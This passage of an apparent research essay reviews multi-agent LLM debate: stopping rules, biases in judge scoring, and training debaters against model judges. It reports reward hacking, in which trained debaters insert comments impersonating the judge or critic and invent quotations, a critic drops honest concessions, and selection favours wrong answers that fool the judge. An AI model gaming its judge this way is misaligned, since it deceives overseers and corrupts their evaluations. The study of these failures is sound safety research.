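This treats every round as fresh evidence, but agents that have read each other's answers tend to repeat themselves. If the judge gives 0.7 in the first round and the agents then restate the same positions, a second 0.7 takes the total to 4.29. The test would stop the debate even though the second round added no new evidence.

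Morandi simulated this problem by making each score depend on the one before. With independent scores, the two error rates were 1.5% and 1.7%. They rose to 4.4% and 4.8% at a correlation of 0.41, and to 6.5% and 7.2% at 0.6. He suggests that the correlation in real debates is between 0.2 and 0.5, but the simulation doesn't establish that. In debates with more repetition, the error rates would exceed the promised 5%.

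In another simulation, the test reached the right conclusion 98.3% of the time, in an average of 2.38 rounds. Stopping at the first score of 0.85 or more was right 79.5% of the time and took 6.79 rounds. Stopping when two successive scores were within 0.05 of each other was no better than guessing.

The comparison is unfair to the 0.85 rule, because scores that high were rare even with consensus. By my calculation from the same distributions, a rule that applied a cut-off of 0.55 to a single score would be right about 83% of the time. The other rule failed because two scores can be close by chance, whether or not the agents have converged.

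### When agreement does not track correctness

Morandi also ran the test on real models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, about 200 of each. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge.

| Questions | Method | Correct | Rounds | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
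| GSM8K | Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the test cut the number of calls by nearly three-quarters compared with five rounds of debate. But a simple vote used even fewer calls and was at least as accurate, so debate had no benefit for the test to preserve. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

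The MMLU result shows the test's main weakness. For these runs, Morandi fitted f₁ to debates that ended in a correct answer and f₀ to debates that ended in a wrong one. The judge's agreement scores averaged 0.93 for correct answers and 0.95 for wrong ones. They carried almost no information about correctness, so Λ hardly moved and nearly every debate ran to the limit. Morandi reasonably thinks users can spot this problem before relying on the test, since it was already visible in the 40 questions used to fit the distributions.

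On GSM8K, the averages were 0.85 for correct answers and 0.38 for wrong ones. The gap is large, but the average for wrong answers probably comes from very few of them, because 40 questions at 99% accuracy would produce fewer than one wrong answer on average.

A question like the library's has no correct answers to fit the distributions to. They could only be fitted to debates that people had labelled as agreement or disagreement. The test would then detect agreement, but there would be no evidence that agreement was a good sign.

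### Waiting for the results to settle

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ends debates when the pattern of results across a whole set of questions stops changing. Seven copies of a model judge each question, read one another's judgements and revise their own for up to ten rounds. After each round, the method counts how many of the seven are right on each question and fits a smooth curve to the distribution of these counts. It then calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative versions of this round's curve and the previous round's. The debates end when this gap is below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

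In tests on 22 combinations of a model and a set of questions, the method stopped the debate after two to eight rounds. Compared with running the full ten rounds, stopping early lowered accuracy in 18 combinations and left it unchanged in the other four. The losses averaged about a third of a point and were never much more than one point.

Stable results can still be bad. On one set of questions, the seven judges quickly moved towards being either all right or all wrong. On another, BIG-Bench, a majority vote of Llama 3.1 8B was right 81.8% of the time before any debate, and ten rounds of debate reduced this to 74.0%. The stability rule can't detect a loss of accuracy, and it ended the debates after seven rounds, when accuracy had already fallen to 73.7%.

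As described, the method also needs the correct answers to count the correct judgements. It sets one stopping point for a whole set of questions, so it could help someone choose a standard length for similar debates, but not decide when to end a particular debate about library fines. Counting votes for each answer instead would avoid the need for known answers, but it would measure agreement rather than correctness.

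### Training a moderator to stop

A model can also be trained to decide whether to stop the debate. In *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), two debaters answered a question and revised their answers for up to five rounds. After each round, a trained moderator read the question and the latest answers, then either continued the debate or stopped it and gave a final answer.

Training rewarded the moderator for using the required format, giving a correct final answer, and stopping at the right time. It earned the timing reward by stopping when at least one debater had the correct answer, or continuing when neither did. The rewards were calculated from known answers, which the moderator was never given and didn't need after training.

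To measure the effects of stopping and choosing the answer separately, they tested each skill without the other. Every model in the table is Llama 3.1 8B, and the figures are percentages of correct answers. GSM8K, AMC and MATH500 contain mathematics problems, while StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
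| Ordinary prompted judge | 80.0 | 25.3 | 33.6 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Trained stopping, majority vote | 79.4 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Trained stopping, prompted judge | 80.4 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 |
| Fixed length, trained final answer | 81.8 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Trained stopping and final answer | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

Using the trained moderator only to decide when to stop the debate added little, except on StrategyQA. Using it only to choose the answer did no better on average than the ordinary judge. Using it for both averaged 57.3%, compared with 52.8% for the ordinary judge. The moderator may have learned to stop when it could pick out the right answer, which doesn't help if something else makes the final choice. A smaller moderator had a less consistent advantage, and did worse than an ordinary judge on AMC and MATH500.

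On 500 MMLU questions, a correct answer had appeared by the time the debate stopped in 385 debates with the untrained moderator and in 351 with the trained one, which usually stopped sooner. But the untrained moderator then gave a wrong answer in 77 of those 385 debates, and the trained one in only 15 of the 351. Training therefore raised the number of correct final answers from 308 to 336.

So stopping earlier probably lost some correct answers, but better choices more than made up for them. The loss may be smaller than the fall from 385 to 351 suggests, because a debater that keeps changing its answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the right option by luck.

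These counts also show that the trained moderator never found a correct answer that both debaters had missed, a limit the paper doesn't discuss. On each of the five benchmarks, its number of correct final answers equals the number of debates in which a debater had given the correct answer, minus those in which the moderator then chose wrongly. So if it stops a debate before either debater has given the correct answer, the final answer will be wrong. By the same calculation, the untrained moderator gave three correct answers on AMC and 14 on MATH500 that no debater had given.

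### What a system loses by cutting things out

SocraSynth's loop moves to the closing statements when the quality of the debate falls, which conflicts with using scores to direct the debate. A directive might help after a weak exchange, but the agents instead finish with the weak arguments still in the record and no chance to answer them. A better rule would send a directive after the first fall in quality and stop only if the next exchange didn't improve.

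Stopping the debate when the agents agree risks losing a correct dissenting view, because a rule that only measures disagreement can't distinguish an agent that gave in to pressure from one that found its mistake. The moderator could reduce this risk by asking any agent that changes its answer to name the argument that persuaded it. If the agent can't, the debate should probably continue.

Rejecting an argument is riskier late in a debate. MACI raises its thresholds as progress stalls, so an objection in the fourth round may have to meet a higher standard than the claims it challenges met in the first. This is sensible if late arguments are mostly repetition, but a mistake if an agent has just found a flaw in a shared assumption, especially since evidence for an unexpected answer may not resemble what the moderator was told to expect. A system could set aside low-scoring arguments instead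 of deleting them, and let the final judge read them after the rest of the debate.

Silencing an agent removes every argument it might have made, including replies to criticism of its earlier ones. With three agents, the other two can still challenge each other. In a two-sided debate like the library's, silencing the lower-scoring debater for a round would leave the judge to score its opponent's next turn without a reply.

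## How score feedback changes the debate it measures

A score that silences a debater or triggers a directive changes what the judge reads next. Suppose the judge in the library debate gives a 5 to debater A's point about getting books back, sends A a directive, and gives the new version a 7. The directive may have improved the point, but the score could also have risen because the 5 was too low by chance, because the judge saw its own earlier score, or because A found out what this judge likes to read. The debate now contains more about getting books back than about anything else, which could sway the verdict even if the 7 is accurate. All of this can happen within one debate, without any training.

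### Why the lowest score tends to rise

Suppose A has five arguments that all deserve a 6, and the judge's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The lowest of the five scores will average about 4.84, which is 1.16 points too low. If the judge scores that argument again, the new score will average 6, so the argument will appear to improve by 1.16 points on average even though A hasn't changed it.

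The second score will be higher than the first in five cases out of six, because it is lower only if it happens to be the lowest of all six scores. The more arguments the system has to choose from, the larger the false gain:

| Number of arguments | Average gain from rescoring the lowest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The effect is smaller when the arguments really differ in quality, because a low score then partly reflects a weak argument. If the true quality of the five arguments also has a standard deviation of one point, the average false gain falls to 0.82 points.

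Repeatedly rescoring whichever of the five equal arguments currently has the lowest score can make a debater's whole case seem to improve. After four rescorings, the arguments' average score ends up about 0.58 points too high. Sending the opponent to attack the highest-scoring argument causes the opposite error. That argument's score falls by 1.16 on average when the judge rescores it, so even a useless attack will seem to have worked.

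Model judges sometimes change their scores for no good reason. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), language models repeatedly edited college application essays using a model judge's scores and comments. In one example, the model returned an essay unchanged, but the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8. The judge repeated its previous written assessment word for word, then added two requests for more material. Its prompt had grown by one round, so random error may not account for the whole change, but nothing in the essay can explain it.

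### When judges can see earlier scores

An experiment on a televised election debate shows how much a visible running score can influence people. Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, had 150 students watch the last of the 2010 UK debates live in two lecture theatres. A moving line on the screen, known as "the worm", supposedly showed the reactions of a group of undecided voters. In fact, one of the researchers controlled it from his office. In one room the line favoured Gordon Brown, and in the other it favoured Nick Clegg. Afterwards, the students said who had won:

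| Line the students saw | Brown | Clegg | Cameron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured Brown | 47% | 35% | 13% |
| Favoured Clegg | 9% | 79% | 4% |

The line also affected students who said they disagreed with it. Only 13% were sure that someone had manipulated it. The size of the effect is less certain than it looks in the table, because each version appeared in only one room and students may have reacted to the people around them. But a poll of 61 students who had watched the debate elsewhere found a much more even split, so the line probably had a large effect.

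AI judges can also be swayed by a score that carries no information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

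The experiment included no high earlier scores, so it can't show whether these would raise later ones. The prompt also gave an attempt number, which may have contributed to the effect. On one text, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, as if it mattered only that the text had failed before. On another text, the size of the drop depended on the earlier score.

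A second experiment used real messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the labels when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. In a debate, a judge that sees its earlier scores could likewise keep giving a low score to an argument it misread in the first exchange, even after the debater had improved it. This works against the false gain from rescoring the lowest argument, so the scores alone can't show whether an apparent improvement is too large or too small.

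D3's jurors also see the judge's scores before they vote. Harrasse and colleagues report that pairs of jurors agreed 89.5% of the time on average, which they take as a sign that the jurors' different personas complement each other. But all the jurors are the same model and have read the same scores, which may explain some of the agreement.

Hiding earlier scores from the judge doesn't remove every influence of earlier material. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the outcomes and the facts of earlier cases pushed a model's decisions in opposite directions. The facts had a contrast effect. Other researchers had found a similar effect in judgements of search results, where a document gets a lower score after a highly relevant one. If the same happens in debates, an excellent argument from A could lower the score of B's next argument even if the judge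 sees no scores.

### Writing for the judge

A debater can adapt to its judge without training, because the judge's comments are in its prompt. D3 also makes pleasing the judge part of its advocates' task, by giving them a list of criteria that closely matches the judge's and telling them to "use rhetoric and persuasion to win over the audience".

The essay example from Pan and colleagues shows how little a draft may need to change to get a higher score. The judge suggested that the writer explore how the experience had "shaped their leadership style". The next draft added two sentences at the end saying that the experience had "shaped my understanding of leadership" and had influenced "my leadership style". They described no new event and gave no example. The judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9.

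The full study tested how often judges and people disagree about such edits. It used 23 essays and two models now long out of date, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same model played both author and judge, and each essay went through five rounds of editing. Three people with a background in the humanities then scored each version using the same rubric, and nobody scored two versions from the same series of edits. An "offline" copy of the judge also scored each version without seeing the earlier rounds.

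With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop gave the edited essays much higher scores than people did, and the human scores fell after the last edit. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the end. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which both the judge's scores and the human scores for GPT-3.5's edits kept rising.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge shared the same blind spots because they were the same model. But the offline judge was also that model, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the inflated scores seem to have come mainly from something in the history the online judge saw, rather than from the essays alone.

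When the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant, even when the judge saw more. Seeing earlier rounds therefore doesn't fully explain the gap either. But each setting had only 23 series of essays, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gap.

Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) report in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that repeatedly revising tweets to make them more engaging also made them more toxic. A debater could similarly raise its persuasiveness score by becoming more hostile, and a judge that scores only persuasiveness would not penalise the hostility.

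A debater can also easily raise its score by imitating the judge's style. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), models paraphrased translations and made them worse, but rated the results as improvements. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case in which a change to a system's prompt raised the pass rate for its written reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed. That prompt carried over from one task to the next, unlike feedback within a debate, but a debater that reads the judge's comments could copy the judge's vocabulary too.

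### How directives change the balance of a debate

Suppose the library debate covers five points, and each side writes 100 words on each point. The judge then sends A two directives about returning books, and each directive produces a 100-word turn and a 100-word reply. That point now takes up 600 of the debate's 1,400 words, or 43%, up from 20%.

A judge that reads the whole transcript may take the extra exchanges about one point as a sign that the point is central. If the system awards points for each challenge, those exchanges also count directly towards the average. The other four points may look thin only because nobody asked for more about them.

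Giving the point extra space is reasonable if returning books is the main question. But if the system chose the point because it had the lowest score, the choice may have been an accident. When five arguments are equally good, only the judge's errors determine which one gets the extra space.

None of the studies discussed here measured how this affects verdicts. The closest evidence is from *MADRAG*, where many wrong essay marks came from a judge that had adopted the debaters' framing. In a steered debate, the judge's earlier scores would have helped create the framing it adopts.

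One remedy is to give the final judge an equally long summary of each point, although a summary can leave out the detail that should decide the debate. Another is to have the judge set each point's weight before the debate starts. The weights then don't depend on how much text each point gets, but a debater can no longer show that a neglected point is more important than it seemed.

### The case for feedback

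If the library is meant to hold the best arguments on both sides, it is good for the arguments to change. But it is harmful to treat a higher score from the steering judge as independent evidence that they improved. A teacher's comments on a draft can make an essay much better, but a higher mark from the same teacher may partly reflect that the student did what the teacher asked.

Good feedback can greatly improve a model's revisions. In *RefineBench* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate stayed below 5% when it revised its own work without guidance. With guidance based on a checklist, it rose from 4.7% to 69.7% by the fifth attempt. Showing the model the whole checklist raised its fifth-attempt pass rate by 43.6 points, so the model mainly struggled to know what to fix. The same checklist defined success, which is fair if it covers what matters. A debate judge's feedback is less reliable, because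 the judge may ask for changes that don't improve the argument.

A newer study compares a judge's feedback with a general request to revise. Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, had GPT-5.6 Sol draft patents for nine inventions and revise them over several rounds. A separate model judge scored the drafts from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores for a fast setting and one that spends longer reasoning:

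| Setting | First draft | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Longer reasoning | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

Most of the gain in the fast setting, and about half of the gain in the other, came without feedback. Feedback added around 0.4 points in each setting, but the same judge wrote the feedback and gave the scores.

A patent attorney independently scored 22 drafts from the wider project, on average 1.85 points lower than the judge did. Their scores correlated strongly on the quality of figures (0.83) but hardly at all on the strength of the claims (0.10), which define what a patent protects. The study doesn't report whether the attorney also preferred the drafts revised with feedback, so the extra 0.4 points could be real improvement or a reward for following the judge's advice.

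In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) used a task with ground truth. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite copied images of tables into HTML, revised each copy seven times, and also served as the judge. On 476 financial tables, accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on a scale from 0 to 1. It barely changed on 272 tables from other kinds of documents.

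Kim then removed the judge's specific comments and left only a general request to improve. The loss was practically identical on the 99 financial tables that allowed a direct comparison. The comments had made the model change its output more often, but the changes did not make the tables more accurate on average.

This is better evidence than the patent scores because the judge had no part in measuring the result. But a table has one correct version, and the first copy was often close to it, so revision could do more damage than it would to a half-developed argument. Kim's judge also gave both versions the same score in 37.5% to 49.1% of pairs, even though the versions differed. If debate judges give equal scores as often, several arguments will often tie for lowest, and a rule that targets the lowest-scoring one will need a way to break the tie.

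### Keeping a separate measurement

The least compute-intensive way to remove the false gain from rescoring is to score the chosen argument again before sending the directive, and to use only this second score as the baseline. The first score is then used only to choose the argument. This takes one extra model call per directive. If the judge always gives identical text the same score, the second score will have the same error as the first. The baseline then has to be the score of a paraphrase that adds no content, though the paraphrase may be slightly better or worse than the original.

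Rescoring the arguments that nobody changed gives more information. In the example with five equal arguments, the lowest score rises by 1.16 on average and the other four fall by 0.29 each on average, so the overall average stays the same. If all five rise, the judge has probably started giving higher scores for the same quality. The rescoring takes four more calls after each exchange, and the judge must not see its old scores, or it may repeat them.

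Removing earlier scores is more dependable than telling a judge to ignore them. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a warning on one text that GPT-4.1 had scored 0.43 points lower after seeing an earlier score. With the warning, the drop was 0.46 points, and with an instruction to reason step by step, it was 0.63. The warning worked better with the labelled messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without a wrong earlier label. It might therefore help in some debates, but it would need testing for each judge and task.

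A system can instead give debaters the reasons for their scores without the numbers. A debater can act on "you never explained how books would come back" without knowing that the argument got a 5. It loses some sense of which faults are serious, although the system can direct it to address a particular one. The final judge should see neither the scores nor the reasons, because a comment such as "this is your weakest point" reveals almost as much as a number.

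Hiding all earlier scores also removes a reference that could keep the judge's scale steady. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) deliberately anchors the judge by showing it a scored example of a similar task. A debate system could include the same scored argument from an unrelated debate in every scoring prompt. This might keep the scale steady without revealing the current debaters' earlier scores.

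A held-out judge gives the most independent check, provided it reads a transcript without the scores, feedback and directives. The essay study suggests that hiding the history can matter even when both judges are the same model. Using a different model is safer, since it may not share the first judge's biases.

A held-out judge should use a different scoring method as well as a different model. If all the judges use Chang's CRIT formula, dropping a weak argument can raise a debater's score with every one of them, even if the judges are different models.

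It doesn't matter if the held-out judge is consistently one point harsher, because Wahi shows that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The main drawback of a held-out judge, besides the extra reading, is that it is no longer held out once designers use its scores to select the system. This happens, for example, if a designer tries ten versions of a directive and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

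### An experiment with four arms

These remedies make the measurement more trustworthy, but they can't show whether directives help. For that, an experiment could run debates on questions with known answers and randomly assign each debate to one of four arms. In every arm, the judge would score five points for each side after the first exchange. The arms would differ in what the debaters receive:

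| Arm | Scores for the debater's own points | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | No | None |
| Random target | Yes | Develop a point chosen at random |
| Score only | Yes | None |
| Score with directive | Yes | Develop the lowest-scoring point |

Each debater would then write one more turn in response to its opponent's. The debaters without feedback would need this extra turn too, since the patent drafts improved a good deal from revision alone. Both sides would get the same treatment so that the directives didn't favour one answer.

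All the turns would have to be the same length, in case length affects the scores. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024), revised texts kept getting longer and their scores kept rising, even though the revisions often ignored the feedback. The judge would write the instructions for the randomly chosen points in as much detail as the others. Otherwise, a difference between those two arms might come from better instructions instead of a better choice of target.

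A held-out judge would read each debate without the scores or instructions, and the main result would be how often it chose the correct answer. Comparing the two arms that receive instructions would show whether choosing a target by its low score works better than choosing one at random. Comparing the directive arm with the score-only arm would show whether the instruction has any effect beyond that of the score, and comparing the score-only arm with the no-feedback arm would show the effect of the score alone.

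The researchers should also record the steering judge's scores. If those scores rise most after directives, but the held-out judge is no more accurate than when the directives target random points, the low scores have not helped to find the points that matter.

The experiment would need about 1,250 debates in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct verdicts from 70% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Using the same questions in every arm would reduce that number, because some of the variation comes from the questions.

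## Training debaters to raise the judge's score

Feedback gives a debater a few chances to adapt to its judge during a debate, but the debater starts afresh in the next one. Best-of-N selection and training optimise for the score far more strongly, because they compare many versions of a turn and favour the ones the judge scores highest.

### Why more selection can make answers worse

Suppose a model can write ten solutions to a problem, all equally likely. Four are correct, and the judge gives each an 8. Five are wrong and get a 5. The tenth is also wrong, but something in it fools the judge into giving it a 9. If best-of-N draws N of these at random, allowing repeats, it keeps a correct solution when the draw includes at least one 8 and no 9. The probability of this is 0.9ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ.

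| Solutions drawn | Average score of the one kept | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 40% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 60% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 35% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 12% |

A little selection helps because it removes the solutions that the judge can tell are wrong. More selection picks the one wrong solution that the judge seriously overrates. Someone who saw only the scores would think the solutions were still improving.

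Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward to change the model itself. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, run eight debates on each question and compare each debater's rewards with its average. For example, if a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and a debater wins two of the eight, its average is 0.25. The algorithm then weights the debater's turns in the wins by +0.75, which makes them more likely, and its turns in the losses by −0.25, which makes them less likely. Each training step covers 64 questions, so the judge scores 51,200 debates in 100 steps.

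Training can also find tricks that best-of-N would miss, because best-of-N can choose only among turns the original model writes reasonably often. Training can make a rare trick slightly more common at each step until the model uses it all the time.

A trick that works on one question may also work on others. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on a fifth of their mathematics problems. Using less data lowered the reward on unseen problems much more when the reward came from known answers than when it came from a judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

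### Early results with persuasive debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results from selecting debaters this way, and they were encouraging. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. For each turn, a separate model picked the most persuasive of up to 16 candidate responses.

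With debates of this kind, the model judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it had only the question and the two possible answers. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because selection helped a debater more when it was defending the correct answer. The effect also appeared with judges whose preferences were not used in the selection. When one model argued for an answer without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

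However, the debaters had an unusual advantage: a tool that checked their quotations from the story. The judge was told to trust only verified ones, so a debater on the wrong side couldn't simply invent evidence.

In the same study, selecting the best of several drafts made debaters more persuasive than having them revise a draft in response to a critique. Khan and colleagues also let human judges question the debaters after each round, so the judges could direct the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. This didn't change their accuracy. That is a reason not to assume that directing a debate improves the verdict, though it doesn't test directives based on scores, since the judges were free to ask anything.

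Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used training instead of selection in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and judge accuracy also rose. In both studies, the experimenters assigned the debaters their answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model trained to win debates would choose better answers itself.

### Selecting from a tree of debates

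Arcadia Alignment examined that question with best-of-N. In its experiments, a proposer writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and in some versions the proposer writes a rebuttal. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question's tree of about 52,500 turns cost roughly $500 to generate.

The judge answers only "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the total probability it gives to "yes" and "no". The researchers then work backwards through the tree:

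1. For each critique, favour the rebuttals that leave the proposer with the highest score.
2. For each solution, favour the critiques that leave the proposer with the lowest score.
3. Favour the solutions that still have the highest scores.
4. Check how often the favoured solutions are correct, using the known answers.

The strength of each preference depends on N. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of 50, best-of-N keeps it with probability (r/50)ᴺ − ((r − 1)/50)ᴺ. For N = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance. With this formula, the researchers can vary the pressure on each role separately without generating more text.

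An invented example with two solutions shows what a critic can add:

| Solution | Score without a critic | Scores after three critiques | Average | After the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The judge alone would pick the wrong solution. Averaging over ordinary critiques is enough to correct the choice. Selecting the most damaging critique widens the gap between the solutions but doesn't change which one wins.

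The main experiment used 28 questions from three sources: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had solved each question in one to four of eight attempts. The judge was a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B.

On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. On ARC-AGI-1, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. The critic also helped on the Lean proofs. The rebuttal helped on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but not on the proofs, where it made the proposer win more often with wrong answers.

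Longer debates also give the models more text to work with, so the researchers tried giving the proposer an equally large thinking budget instead of a debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but worse on the Lean proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three. A follow-up analysis posted under the study explains that this is partly because the "unoptimised" critic was already an average over many critiques, and most of the benefit came from that averaging. So the result doesn't show that one ordinary critique is as good as a carefully selected one. The experiment also couldn't detect small benefits, because stronger selection makes the estimates depend on fewer critiques.

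Two critiques of the same proposal show what the judge responded to. The problem was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree-shaped network, and the proposer's formula was wrong. One critic tried small cases and found that the formula seemed to match each one, but still insisted that it must fail somewhere. The proposer's score was 0.59. Another critic tried the case of two points joined to a centre and said the right answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, which brought the proposer's score down to 0.

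Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on that case, but the right answer is 5, because the first move reaches one of the outer points and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The critic reached the right conclusion with bad arithmetic, and the judge gave it full credit. Selecting critiques by this judge's score would reward them for giving definite numbers rather than correct ones.

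### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

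The same model plays both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. The judge then decides eight times, independently, whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25, before any penalties for length or formatting. Averaging the votes makes the reward less noisy.

The researchers compared this arrangement with three others. In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge votes on it without a critique. In the rebuttal version, Alice answers Bob before the vote. In the third, Alice's reward comes from the known answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge-based reward could achieve.

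To detect reward hacking, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the known answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means perfect judgement, and 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance.

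Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are correct. The judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. After more training, Alice still gets 70 right, but the judge now accepts 69 of them and 24 of the wrong ones. Although she is no better at mathematics, her average reward has risen from 0.72 to 0.93, while the MCC has fallen to 0.33.

In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. With Bob's critiques, it stayed stable for much longer. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems not used in training:

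| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. After the peak, accuracy fell in the baseline but levelled off with a critic. This difference matters more in practice, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop the baseline's training.

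The comparison was not quite even, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, to keep training stable, and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Slower learning would delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because accuracy in the debate runs had levelled off about 40% of the way through training. A baseline with the same lower rate would show how much of the difference the rate explains.

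In the baseline, Alice used crude tricks, writing comments in her solutions that were made to look as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had changed the judge. When Alice faced a critic, she did not develop these habits, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

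The researchers also tried two simpler remedies without a critic. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, reward hacking happened faster. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. So breaking an argument into parts for the judge to check does not by itself protect the score.

### When a rebuttal helps

With the ordinary judge, letting Alice rebut Bob had no advantage. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC then held up best with a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither, and accuracy followed the same order. Training with a rebuttal against the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with only a critique against the ordinary judge.

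The rebuttal made the reward more accurate, but the debaters still did not argue well. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem. Alice used bold type, capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals.

### Rewards can override instructions

In most of the debate runs, Bob's prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm that a solution was correct if he found no serious mistake, but his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the solution. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved like a Bob whose prompt told him to make the strongest case against Alice.

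In contrast, when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training gradually made her ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to normal.

If the judge gives lower scores to debaters that admit they have no evidence, debaters trained on those scores will learn to stop admitting it, even when a directive requires them to admit it.

### Word limits and deeper arguments

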